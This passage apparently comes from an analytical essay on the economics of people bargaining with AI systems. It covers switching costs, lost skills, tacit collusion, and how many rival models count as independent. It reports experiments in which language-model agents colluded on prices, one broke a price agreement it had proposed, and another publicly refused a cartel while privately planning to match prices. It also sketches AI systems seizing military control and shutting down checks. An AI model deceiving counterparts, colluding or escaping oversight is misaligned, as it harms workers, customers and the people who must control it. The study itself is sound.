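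Losing engineers also makes it harder to manage without AI. If the town's own team could run the water supply for 150 a year, no AI system could charge more than that, however much it cost to switch to another system. If the team has gone and replacing it would cost 300, the limit rises to 300. Lost skills therefore worsen people's disagreement point as well as their outside option, so even an AI system with no rivals could benefit from the loss.

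### How dependent people already are

Software developers seem to switch between models easily. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where a buyer can change models by editing one line of text. A leading model version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer versions from rival companies took about four-fifths of what it lost. A version's share of programming use halved in nine weeks, but its share of role-play use took seven months to halve. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data and probably switch more slowly.

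*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that just over half of the firms using AI through Microsoft's Azure service used only one model in a given month. Most of the others did more than 90 per cent of their work with one model. This doesn't prove lock-in, because a firm can use one model at a time and still switch often. But nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI, so even a firm that used several may have depended on one supplier.

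Price differences are also hard to interpret. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, which only their developers can license, handled about 80 per cent of the text on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open models cost far less and reached about 90 per cent of the closed models' performance. Switching costs could explain why customers kept using closed models, but so could a willingness to pay for the best model, especially on OpenRouter, where switching is easy. A large enough saving can persuade a firm to move. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly transferred all its work from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

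A customer's history with one supplier can make it more expensive to switch to another, even when the other's ordinary price is lower. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of continuing a long conversation with a DeepSeek model with the cost of moving it to a Qwen model. DeepSeek had stored its processing of the conversation. For each unit of text, Qwen charged about 20 times as much to process the history from the beginning as DeepSeek charged to reuse what it had stored. Without that stored processing, Qwen would have been the less expensive choice, since it charged 44 per cent less than DeepSeek to process the same history from the beginning.

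In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority emphasised both barriers to switching and the ability of different companies' products to work together, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025).

Suppliers sometimes force people to switch by retiring a version. Zhang and colleagues found that AI companies typically announced a version's retirement after 11 months and stopped running it after 16. By the time of the announcement, the version's share of revenue had fallen to about a fortieth of its peak. But the marketplace was growing so fast that a typical leading version still on sale after a year earned nearly as much as it had soon after launch. A retirement may therefore still disrupt a lot of work.

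### Skills after AI use

Several experiments have found that people do worse when they lose access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had an AI assistant for twelve problems and then worked without it. They solved fewer of the final problems and skipped more than people who had never had the assistant. In the first experiment, more people dropped out of the control group than the AI group, which may have exaggerated the gap, so the researchers designed a second experiment to address this.

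*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who were worse at the puzzles may have asked more often.

The design of an AI tool can also affect how well people work without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which unrestricted AI help made high-school students worse at mathematics when they later worked alone. An AI tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this. According to the paper, short experiments don't show a lasting loss of skill.

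The best-known workplace evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before and 22.4 per cent after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections, including that the patients differed between the two periods and that the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly.

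The evidence that individuals permanently lose skills is therefore weak. But a town can lose the ability to run its water supply without any engineer forgetting anything, if it doesn't replace those who retire.

### A second supplier

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) showed that a monopolist can gain by committing to later competition if customers face large set-up costs.

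Suppose a town must spend 160 to start using an AI system that is worth 150 a year to it for two years and costs the supplier 50 a year to run. The town expects a monopolist to charge 150 in year two, so it will sign up only if the monopolist pays it 10 in year one. If the monopolist can't do that, there is no deal. But if it licenses its technology to a rival and competition brings the year-two price down to 50, the town is willing to pay 90 in year one, and the monopolist makes 40 instead of nothing. If the set-up cost were small, a low first-year price would be enough to persuade the town to sign up.

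Licensing can also protect quality. *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) models suppliers who can put a price in a contract but not a level of quality. In the model, competition with a licensee makes a supplier's promise of good quality believable. An AI system that wants people to rely on it might help a rival for the same reason. The rival would have to make its own decisions, since a copy under the first system's control would offer no protection.

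The customer can also pay for a second supplier. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2026), in *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies*, find that a buyer may do this because a supplier with a competitor risks losing the deal if it haggles. If entering the market costs too much, only one supplier enters. A subsidy would also gain the town nothing in the basic two-year model, because the town has already received the 30 as a discount. A subsidy makes more sense when dependence may grow unexpectedly or the discount goes to someone else.

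### Portability and long contracts

Portability lets people take their data and tools to another supplier. Farrell and Klemperer generally favour policies that make products compatible, because suppliers have too much incentive to keep them incompatible. For AI agents, *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points to the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data, which lowers switching costs. Some of those costs remain because companies handle tools and store information differently. Portability also doesn't replace lost skills. If 20 of the town's switching cost of 90 comes from data formats and 70 from missing engineers, perfect portability only reduces the cost to 70.

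A long contract can fix the later price in advance, but it can't specify everything that might go wrong. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body, which made car bodies. According to Ellingsen and Miettinen, the contract let Fisher decide where to build its plants, so the two companies had to negotiate over each new one. After a dispute about a very large plant, General Motors took over Fisher in 1926.

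Klein and colleagues expect such takeovers when contracts would not protect valuable investments. A town could similarly buy the company whose AI system runs its water supply. The purchase might help if the system acts for its owner, but a system with its own aims might not obey the new owner either.

Contracts also need someone to enforce them. Williamson observes that the possibility of going to court limits what each side can threaten, even when they settle most disputes themselves. The prospect of losing future business can also limit threats to some extent, but not if the customer has nowhere else to go.

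### Keeping people able to do the work

A town could instead keep enough engineers to run the water supply without AI. Suppose the switching cost has grown to 90, so that the AI system can charge 190 in year two. If the engineers could take over for 150, the system could charge no more than 150, which would save the town 40 even if they never took over. Keeping them is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 40 a year. Unlike a second AI system, the engineers would still protect the town if every AI supplier left the market or acted together.

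Klein and colleagues count spending on such standby facilities as a cost of hold-up, because the money could have gone to something more productive. There will therefore be pressure to cut the team in years when nothing goes wrong. The team would probably also need to practice regularly without AI, since engineers who only supervise an AI system might become less able to replace it.

### Handing over political or military control

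A rival supplier, a court or a reserve team can protect people only if the AI system can't shut it down. An AI system that took control of a country's government or armed forces might be able to shut down all three.

Suppose several AI systems compete to run a country's armed forces and offer its people large benefits in advance. In the water example, a careful town could save its early discount to pay the higher price later. Here, saving might not help, because a system that commands the army could take the savings back. If it did, people would keep only what they had already used or what the system couldn't reach.

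Competition could even favour the system that plans to treat people worst. Suppose one system would keep its promises and gain 50 from control, while another would break them and gain 500. The second can offer ten times as much in advance, so people who can't tell the two apart may choose it.

Klein and colleagues mention a similar problem for investors in countries whose governments might not respect property rights. These investors can keep their money out or build only what they can remove. People could likewise refuse to hand over control, or hand over only tasks they could take back, such as planning supply routes but not commanding weapons. They would still have something to withhold if the system broke the agreement, as the operators in Goldstein's example do by keeping the off-switch.

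A limited transfer stays limited only while people can still do the work. If officers stop learning to plan supply routes, the armed forces may become unable to operate without the AI system, even though the law still allows the government to remove it. Control could then pass to the system without anyone deciding to hand it over.

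## When rivals stop competing without an agreement

In the water example, the town gets a first-year discount because two AI systems bid against each other. But if each system predicts that the other will match any lower bid, both may keep their prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion. It requires no communication, unlike the agreement among Silicon Valley employers not to recruit from one another, which left a trail of emails.

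### When outbidding doesn't pay

Suppose five identical AI systems hire from the same 100 technicians every day. A technician's day is worth 60 to each system, and the technicians won't work for less than 20. If all five pay 20, each hires 20 technicians and gains 800 a day. One system could offer slightly more than 20, hire all 100 and gain almost 4,000 that day. But from the next day the others would bid against it, the wage would rise to 60, and none would gain anything.

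If δ is the systems' discount factor from one day to the next, paying 20 for ever is worth

800 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 800/(1 − δ).

This is at least 4,000 if δ is at least 0.8. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive the general condition for sellers who share a monopoly profit, and it applies equally to buyers who hold down a wage. With *n* identical rivals, none gains by breaking ranks if

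δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two rivals, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each member of a larger group has a smaller share to lose and can take more from the others.

The threshold depends on how many technicians each system can use, but not on how much it gains from each one. If each system had work for only 25, a system that resumed competing would gain about 1,000 instead of 4,000, and a discount factor of 0.2 would be enough to deter it.

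### Speed and patience

A discount factor also depends on how long each period lasts. Suppose AI systems discount the future by 10 per cent a year, so that 110 next year is worth 100 now. If they can change their offers only once a year, δ is 0.909, which is just high enough to meet the condition with 11 rivals. If they can change them every minute, δ is so close to 1 that the condition holds even with millions of rivals.

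| How often the systems can change their offers | Largest number that can hold the wage down |
|---|---|
| Every five years | 2 |
| Every year | 11 |
| Every month | 126 |
| Every day | about 3,800 |
| Every minute | about 5.5 million |

In this model, patience and speed matter more than the number of rivals. Even systems that discounted the future by 50 per cent a year could hold the wage down among 1.3 million rivals if they moved every minute. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that automated repricing lets sellers in online markets monitor each other and retaliate at machine speed.

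Whether a system gains by raising its wage also depends on how quickly workers can respond. If technicians take a day to change jobs and rivals match a higher wage within a minute, the system pays more without attracting anyone. But if it can sign all the technicians to one-year contracts before its rivals react, it keeps the advantage for a year.

People can therefore make tacit collusion harder by offering work in large, infrequent batches. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. If all the technicians in a region signed ten-year contracts on the same day, even two AI systems that discounted the future by 10 per cent a year would bid against each other. But the technicians would then be bound for ten years and face the hold-up risks that long contracts bring.

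### Possible is not the same as likely

There is no known case of millions of employers settling on one low wage without talking. The result depends on three assumptions: every system sees every offer immediately, all the systems are identical, and they all expect the same wage to prevail. The third requires a focal point, an obvious choice that parties can settle on without discussion. This might be a round number or a legal minimum wage.

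Ivaldi and colleagues stress that theory can identify when collusion is possible but is little help in predicting when it will happen. Competition is also stable if each system expects the others to compete. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, found that the European Commission treats tacit collusion in its merger decisions as rare and largely confined to markets with two similar firms. By contrast, Davies and Olczak report that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very different sizes. This suggests that firms run by people usually need to talk in order to collude in larger groups. AI systems might need to talk less, especially if they are copies of one model and reason their way to the same wage.

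### Secret offers

The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that rivals can't punish a price cut they don't notice. Edward Green and Robert Porter later built a formal model of the problem, and Ivaldi and colleagues present a simple version. Applied to hiring, that version has two AI systems that each see only their own wages and applicants. Each day, with probability μ, nobody applies to either system, perhaps because a storm has closed the roads. A system with no applicants can't tell whether this has happened or its rival has secretly outbid it.

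The two systems can then hold wages down only if δ(1 − μ) is at least one half. If μ is 20 per cent, δ must be at least 0.625. If μ is above 50 per cent, they can't hold wages down no matter how patient they are. They also have to start a wage war after some of the bad days, even when neither has cheated, because otherwise each could outbid the other and blame the weather. Technicians are paid well during these wars.

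Secrecy also hurts people, though. In Diamond's model, workers who can't easily compare wages end up with the lowest wage, and advertised terms help them. But the same advertisements immediately show rivals which of them has started competing. A union could reduce this conflict by showing every offer to its members and publishing only averages, months later. Sealed bids also reveal less than an open auction, provided nobody publishes them afterwards. But an AI system might get around these measures by applying for its rivals' jobs under false names.

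### Newcomers, unequal rivals and several markets

New competitors make collusion harder because they reduce the future profits that rivals can expect from it. In one of Ivaldi and colleagues' examples, a newcomer appears in each period with probability μ and competes away that period's profit. For two established rivals, the threshold becomes 1/(2 − μ), which is 0.67 if newcomers appear half the time.

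Innovation has a similar effect, and Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion less of a concern in innovative markets. But innovation may offer less protection when the competitors are AI systems. If a new system arrives about once a year and existing ones adjust their offers every minute, the chance that one arrives before the next adjustment is about 1 in 500,000. The existing systems would then have almost as much reason to hold wages down as if no new system were expected. Wages would rise only once a new system arrived and chose to compete.

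Differences between rivals can matter more. Suppose a technician's day is worth 90 to system A and 60 to system B. In a wage war, A would pay just over 60, hire everyone and keep about 30 per technician. If both paid 20 and hired half the technicians each, A would keep 70 on each one it hired, or 35 per technician in the whole pool. A has little to lose from a war, so its patience threshold for keeping wages low rises from 0.5 to 0.875. If a day were worth 110 to A, it would prefer the war. B could try to prevent a war by letting A hire more than half the technicians, but B would then have more reason to outbid A. Differences in patience also undermine collusion, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026).

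Contact in several markets usually has the opposite effect, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in 1990. Suppose systems A and B are the only employers in a coastal town, and compete with a third system, C, in an inland town. If the towns were separate, the threshold discount factors would be 0.5 on the coast and 0.67 inland. But if A predicts that outbidding B inland will start a wage war on the coast too, it has more to lose by doing so. Ivaldi and colleagues' calculation implies that a discount factor of 0.6 is then enough in both towns, as long as A and B let C hire 40 per cent of the inland workers. General-purpose AI systems could meet in thousands of markets, so they would have many opportunities to link markets in this way.

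### A single decisive prize

Tacit collusion lasts only while each rival expects to gain more from continuing it than from breaking it. Suppose two AI systems gain 50 a year each by holding wages down. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, those future gains are worth about 525 to each system. A contract worth 1,200 then comes up, and only one system can have it. If both bid low, each has an even chance of winning, worth 600. By bidding slightly more, one of them can be sure of getting almost 1,200. The extra amount, almost 600, exceeds the 525 it would lose in a wage war, so the two systems will compete.

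Moving faster doesn't help the rivals, because nobody will offer the contract again. If the winner could shut the loser down, a smaller prize would be enough to make them compete, since the winner wouldn't have to fear retaliation. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about markets in which one firm tends to take all the customers.

People would therefore get the highest bids for things they can hand over only once, such as control of the armed forces. Handing over control in small, reversible steps is safer, but AI systems then bid repeatedly for small prizes instead of once for a large one, which makes it easier for them to keep their bids low.

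### Programs that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, trace the modern evidence to a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues. It used Q-learning, in which a program tries many actions and increasingly chooses those that have earned the highest rewards. The programs came to charge more than the competitive price. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several periods. Fish and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues as empirical support for concern about pricing algorithms. Sceptics doubted that firms would use Q-learning to set prices, because it needs long and expensive training and competitors can exploit it.

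Large language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one product for 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next period. The researchers told the agents to pursue long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that the competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices. With a unit cost of 1, the demand formula implies a competitive price of about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

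Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions. The agents' combined profits came close to the monopoly level when the instructions repeated the importance of profit. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether it would help sellers collude, it replied that it would not.

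The researchers tested whether the agents were avoiding price wars by rewinding the runs to early periods and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about the danger of a price war. On average, this raised the agent's next price by 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These changes are small, but they show that the agents acted on their notes.

The agents retaliated only mildly. Even with the instructions that led to higher prices, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its price by only about 0.01 in the next period. Under the researchers' demand formula, an agent facing a competitor at the monopoly price could raise its profit by about a fifth by cutting its own price to 1.66. If the competitor's reaction remained that weak, the cut would stay profitable. Larger cuts might provoke stronger reactions, but GPT-4 may have kept prices high partly out of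 caution, and a model better at strategy might have undercut its competitor. Still, Fish and colleagues found that the results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

### Choosing how much to produce

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), AI agents chose how much to produce, and total output determined the price. The equivalent in hiring is employers keeping wages low by each hiring fewer people. In nine runs with two GPT-4 agents, average prices ranged from 110 per cent to more than 180 per cent of the Nash price, which is the price when each firm's output is its best response to the other's.

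GPT-4 did reach the Nash price against a simple program that always chose its best response to the previous period. Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the high prices between GPT-4 agents were a strategy, not a mistake. This is plausible but not certain, since an agent that copes well with a predictable opponent might still do badly against one that keeps changing.

They also ran a market with five firms, with market shares of 5 to 35 per cent. Prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash price. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest produced more than its Nash level and at times more than doubled its profit. When best-response programs replaced the two largest firms, the price fell almost to the Nash level. If hiring works the same way, workers might need only a couple of large employers to hire as many people as is most profitable at the time, whatever the other employers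 do.

Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested whether AI could improve at tacit collusion. Two agents set prices, and a language model then read the records and rewrote the agents' shared instructions. After three rounds, total profit had not changed significantly, but prices were steadier and the agents' profits were more even. The new instructions also worked in markets with different demand. Sharing instructions gave the agents a focal point from the start. Copies deployed with the same instructions would also have one, but systems from rival companies would have to find their own.

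Rivals can divide a market instead of fixing a price. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which language-model firms that sold several goods came to specialise in different ones without communicating. AI systems that hired people could keep to different trades or regions, so that each worker would get only one offer. Keeping wages secret would be less useful against this, because the systems could easily spot a rival hiring outside its region.

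### AI shopkeepers that can talk

Andon Labs, the company behind Luna's shop, also runs simulations in which AI models manage competing vending machines for a year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models in a recent game could email one another under pseudonyms. Any deals they made were therefore explicit agreements, but the games still show how models behave when they could profit by undercutting a rival.

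Reece (2026) quotes an account of that game, in which three models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If customers always bought the cheapest drink, three models charging $2.15 would each earn 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents per customer. At $2.14, GPT-5.6 Sol could earn 64 cents on every sale until the others responded.

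Models differ in how readily they collude. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel. The later Claude Opus 4.8 turned down one chance to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules", according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. That reasoning might not stop a system that expected no punishment. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

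NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports a case in which Fable 5 refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. This is the most relevant case for people bargaining with AI systems, because a ban on price agreements would not cover it. More recently, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models in four shared games. The record so far is too mixed to show a trend.

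### When the other side is human

The pricing experiments by Fish, Deshpande and Tian represented customers with demand formulas, in which purchases fall as the price rises. Real people could also resist tacit collusion by forming a union, hiding an offer or choosing when to put a contract out to bid. But an AI system can also persuade people, or pay some of them to accept worse terms for everyone, which it can't do to a formula. Sending an AI agent to shop around doesn't necessarily solve this. *Institutional AI* mentions a study in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, at consumers' expense.

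Most of these experiments also reduce competition to one or two numbers, but a job offer can include pay, hours, housing, training and the right to leave. Ivaldi and colleagues note that when products differ, rivals may not know what counts as resuming competition. AI systems might all pay the same low wage and still compete by offering better housing, much as United Fruit kept wages low and attracted workers with schools and hospitals.

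The agents in the experiments pursued profit because they were instructed to. A system with its own aims might be far more patient than a company, which would make tacit collusion easier to sustain. But it might also have a deadline, such as needing to secure a power supply before a rival did. It would then care little about later wages and have good reason to outbid the others now.

Even successful collusion can't push pay below what people would accept from a single buyer. In the example with five AI systems, collusion lowers the wage from 60 to 20 a day. If a public income raised the technicians' reservation wage to 50, the systems would have to pay at least that much, and collusion would cost each technician at most 10 a day instead of 40.

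## How many rivals are enough, and how different they must be

In theory, any number of AI systems can hold wages down without an agreement if they are patient enough, because the patience threshold for *n* rivals, 1 − 1/*n*, is always below 1. In markets run by people, rivals usually start competing once there are more than a few of them.

### Where small groups end

In *A simple model of imperfect competition*, Selten (1973) worked out such a number for firms that can make binding agreements. Each firm first decides whether to join cartel talks. Those that join can agree on output limits, and then every firm chooses how much to sell.

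Firms in this model can't break a cartel agreement, but they can decline to join one. Suppose a monopolist would earn 100. If all *n* firms join, each earns 100/*n*. If one firm stays out while the rest restrict their output, it earns 25, however many others there are. With four firms, joining also pays 25, so all four join. With five, joining pays only 20, so a firm does better by staying out. Selten calculated that a cartel always forms with two to four firms, but only 22 per cent of the time with five and about 1 per cent with six.

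The dividing line depends on the model's cost and demand formulas, so it could differ in another market. The firms in the model also cannot punish an outsider. AI systems that could might keep a larger group together.

The threshold was lower in laboratory experiments. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran markets in which two to five firms chose how much to produce. They found some collusion with two firms, output near the Nash level with three, and no collusion with four or five.

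Longer games make collusion more likely, but perhaps only between two firms. An earlier study found that very competitive markets slowly became collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth got the same result with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive. AI systems that changed their offers every minute would complete 1,200 rounds in 20 hours.

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, looked for the same effect in 202 isolated American towns. They couldn't observe profits, so they used population. If 800 people can support one doctor, 1,600 should support two, unless competition reduces what a doctor earns from each patient. In one version of their estimates, a town needed about four times as many people for two doctors as for one. With a third doctor, the number of people needed per doctor rose by only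 another 10 per cent, and a fourth made no difference. Dentists showed a similar pattern, but a second plumber had hardly any effect.

This method shows when competition stops changing but doesn't measure how strong it is. A cartel that took in every newcomer would produce the same flat pattern as perfect competition. Bresnahan and Reiss therefore telephoned tyre dealers to ask their prices. After allowing for brand and quality, they found that tyres cost about 8 per cent less in towns with five dealers than in towns with one, and another 20 per cent less in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had far more dealers. The drop from one dealer to five was less than a third of the total reduction, although lower costs in a large city may explain part of the rest.

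### Adding AI agents one at a time

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan, 2026) tests how the number of AI sellers and the differences among them affect collusion. High prices for customers in these experiments are analogous to low wages for workers.

The paper starts with a model of two sellers who keep prices high until one undercuts the other, and then compete forever. Suppose each seller earns 10 a round at the high price, 13 in the round when it undercuts, and 7 a round once they compete. Undercutting gains 3 now and loses 3 in every later round, so it is unprofitable if the seller's discount factor is at least 0.5. Both sellers have to meet this threshold, so one impatient seller is enough to end the arrangement. If the other seller notices undercutting only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.67. If it never notices, undercutting is profitable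 however patient the seller is.

Keppo and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter language model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the output of its own R1 model. The agents saw up to 100 rounds of their own prices, sales and profits, and of their rivals' prices, but not the demand formula. The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones a factor of 0. They ran each set-up ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

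The cost per unit was 1. With two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Two impatient agents charged the competitive price. Patient agents charged more:

| Patient agents | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that many sellers | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
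| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | more than 1,000 |

The third column gives the percentages Keppo and colleagues report, which use 1.47 as the benchmark for every number of sellers. But their demand formula implies that competition would bring the price down to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The fourth column uses these lower benchmarks, which show that five agents competed less fully than the 3 per cent figure suggests. The reported average price also counts only the lowest price in each run's last round, so typical prices may have been higher.

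A third seller made customers worse off. The formula implies that 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, but it is also a round number, and one agent said it chose its price partly because it matched the others' prices. The agents may have settled on 2.00 as a focal point without working out the most profitable price. People who went from two AI counterparts to three could end up worse off in the same way.

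### Which differences broke up collusion

Keppo and colleagues then made two agents differ in one respect at a time. They repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs each. The figures show how far prices rose above 1.47.

| Pair of agents | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% | 36% |
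| One unable to see the other's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% | not tested |
| One large model, one small | 21% | not tested |

The results for patience and data fit the theory. In a typical run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own price at about 1.60. The better-informed agent tried raising its price, got no response, and settled on undercutting its rival at 1.55.

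Calvano and colleagues had shown that Q-learning programs can collude with one another, but here the programs did not settle into a steady pattern with a language model. The language model tried to hold its price steady while the program's price jumped around. The lower figure comes from a program that had stopped learning and the higher one from a program that was still learning. The researchers had allowed these programs up to a billion rounds for training, so 1,000 rounds may not show where the pair with the still-learning program would have ended up.

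A difference in model size had almost no effect on the price. A model with 14 billion parameters and the larger one took 458 rounds to reach a stable price, instead of 195. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and then followed it. Both were patient and could see every price, so the smaller model had no more reason to undercut than the larger one, and no better chance of doing so unnoticed. DeepSeek had also trained both models on R1's output, so the result is little evidence of how a strong system would interact with a weaker one from an unrelated developer.

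Differences between agents weakened collusion less with GPT-5-mini, the more capable model. Unequal patience removed more than half of the price increase with the DeepSeek model but only about a third with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was not necessarily better at colluding, because two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price. Under the demand formula, that price earned them only about 7 per cent more than competing would have, compared with about 50 per cent more at the monopoly price.

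Some evidence from a real market suggests that differences between rivals matter. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

### The effective number of rivals

The effective number of rivals is the number of systems that decide independently, counting a system and its copies or near-copies as one. It is hard to say how to count copies that work for different owners, models trained on one another's output, and models trained on much the same text.

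Researchers who use several language models to judge answers have a similar problem, because judges that make the same mistakes add little to one another. They estimate the effective number as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, every judge counts in full. If *r* is 0.5, two judges count as 1.3, ten as 1.8 and a million as just under 2.

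Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

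The newest models may be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent models. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models from Google. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found this trend among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, whoever made them.

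It also matters whether rivals descend from the same base model. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random starting point of training. Adding the second judge to a panel raised the panel's effective number by just 0.11. Rival companies' models may be alike for other reasons. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as explanations.

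*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such estimates depend on how researchers define independence, and can almost vanish under a different definition. For example, unrelated models will fail on the same questions if those questions are hard for everyone. Kohli adjusted for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each question, and found that it explained less than a seventh of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions. Hossain and colleagues also found that adjusting for difficulty changed little. The similarity in these tests therefore seems real, but 1.4 is a result for three models on one set of questions, and other tasks could give a different number.

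### From shared errors to shared offers

Two identical AI systems with different owners may make the same mistakes when judging answers and still bid against each other for the same technician. Shared mistakes matter more to someone whom one system has already turned down.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs. Up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. The 20 firms gave applicants about the same chance of at least one interview as five or six independent firms would have. Some of those left out may have been wrong for the job, which would give any employer a reason to reject them.

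People at the top of every list may do very well, since many firms want them at once. Kim and colleagues mention an argument that applicants could gain on average, because those with offers have more firms to choose from. Similar AI systems might therefore bid hard for a few people and leave others with no bargaining power.

Similarity could also make tacit collusion easier. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that similar agents can respond in the same way to the same information. If demand for a service fell, for instance, similar systems might all lower their wage offers by the same amount without waiting to see what the others did.

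### How many developers there are

The studies by Hossain, Kohli and Kim cover models from at least ten developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Hossain and colleagues class models from the first four as frontier models. Several of the others publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models.

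Open weights increase the number of owners much more than the number of independent models. Kim and colleagues mention a leaderboard with more than 2,000 models, many of which share a base architecture.

Open models can still add variety. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open models were small, and chose the right answer 66 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent for the frontier models. They were more independent partly because they made mistakes that the better models avoided. Even a very different AI system is no use as a rival bidder if it can't do the job well enough to profit from hiring someone.

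The number of developers is a poor guide to how many counterparts people will face, because copies of one model can act separately or together. Mergers could reduce the number of counterparts, and so could a lead so large that only one system had any use for what people offer.

### Why no number is safe

Two rivals can be enough, as in the Canadian fur trade, where two companies competed fiercely until they merged in 1821. But the tyre prices suggest that even five can be too few. In experiments with people, a small number of rivals is enough for competition, probably partly because people react slowly and doubt what the others will do. AI systems that react within a minute and reason alike would have less delay and less doubt.

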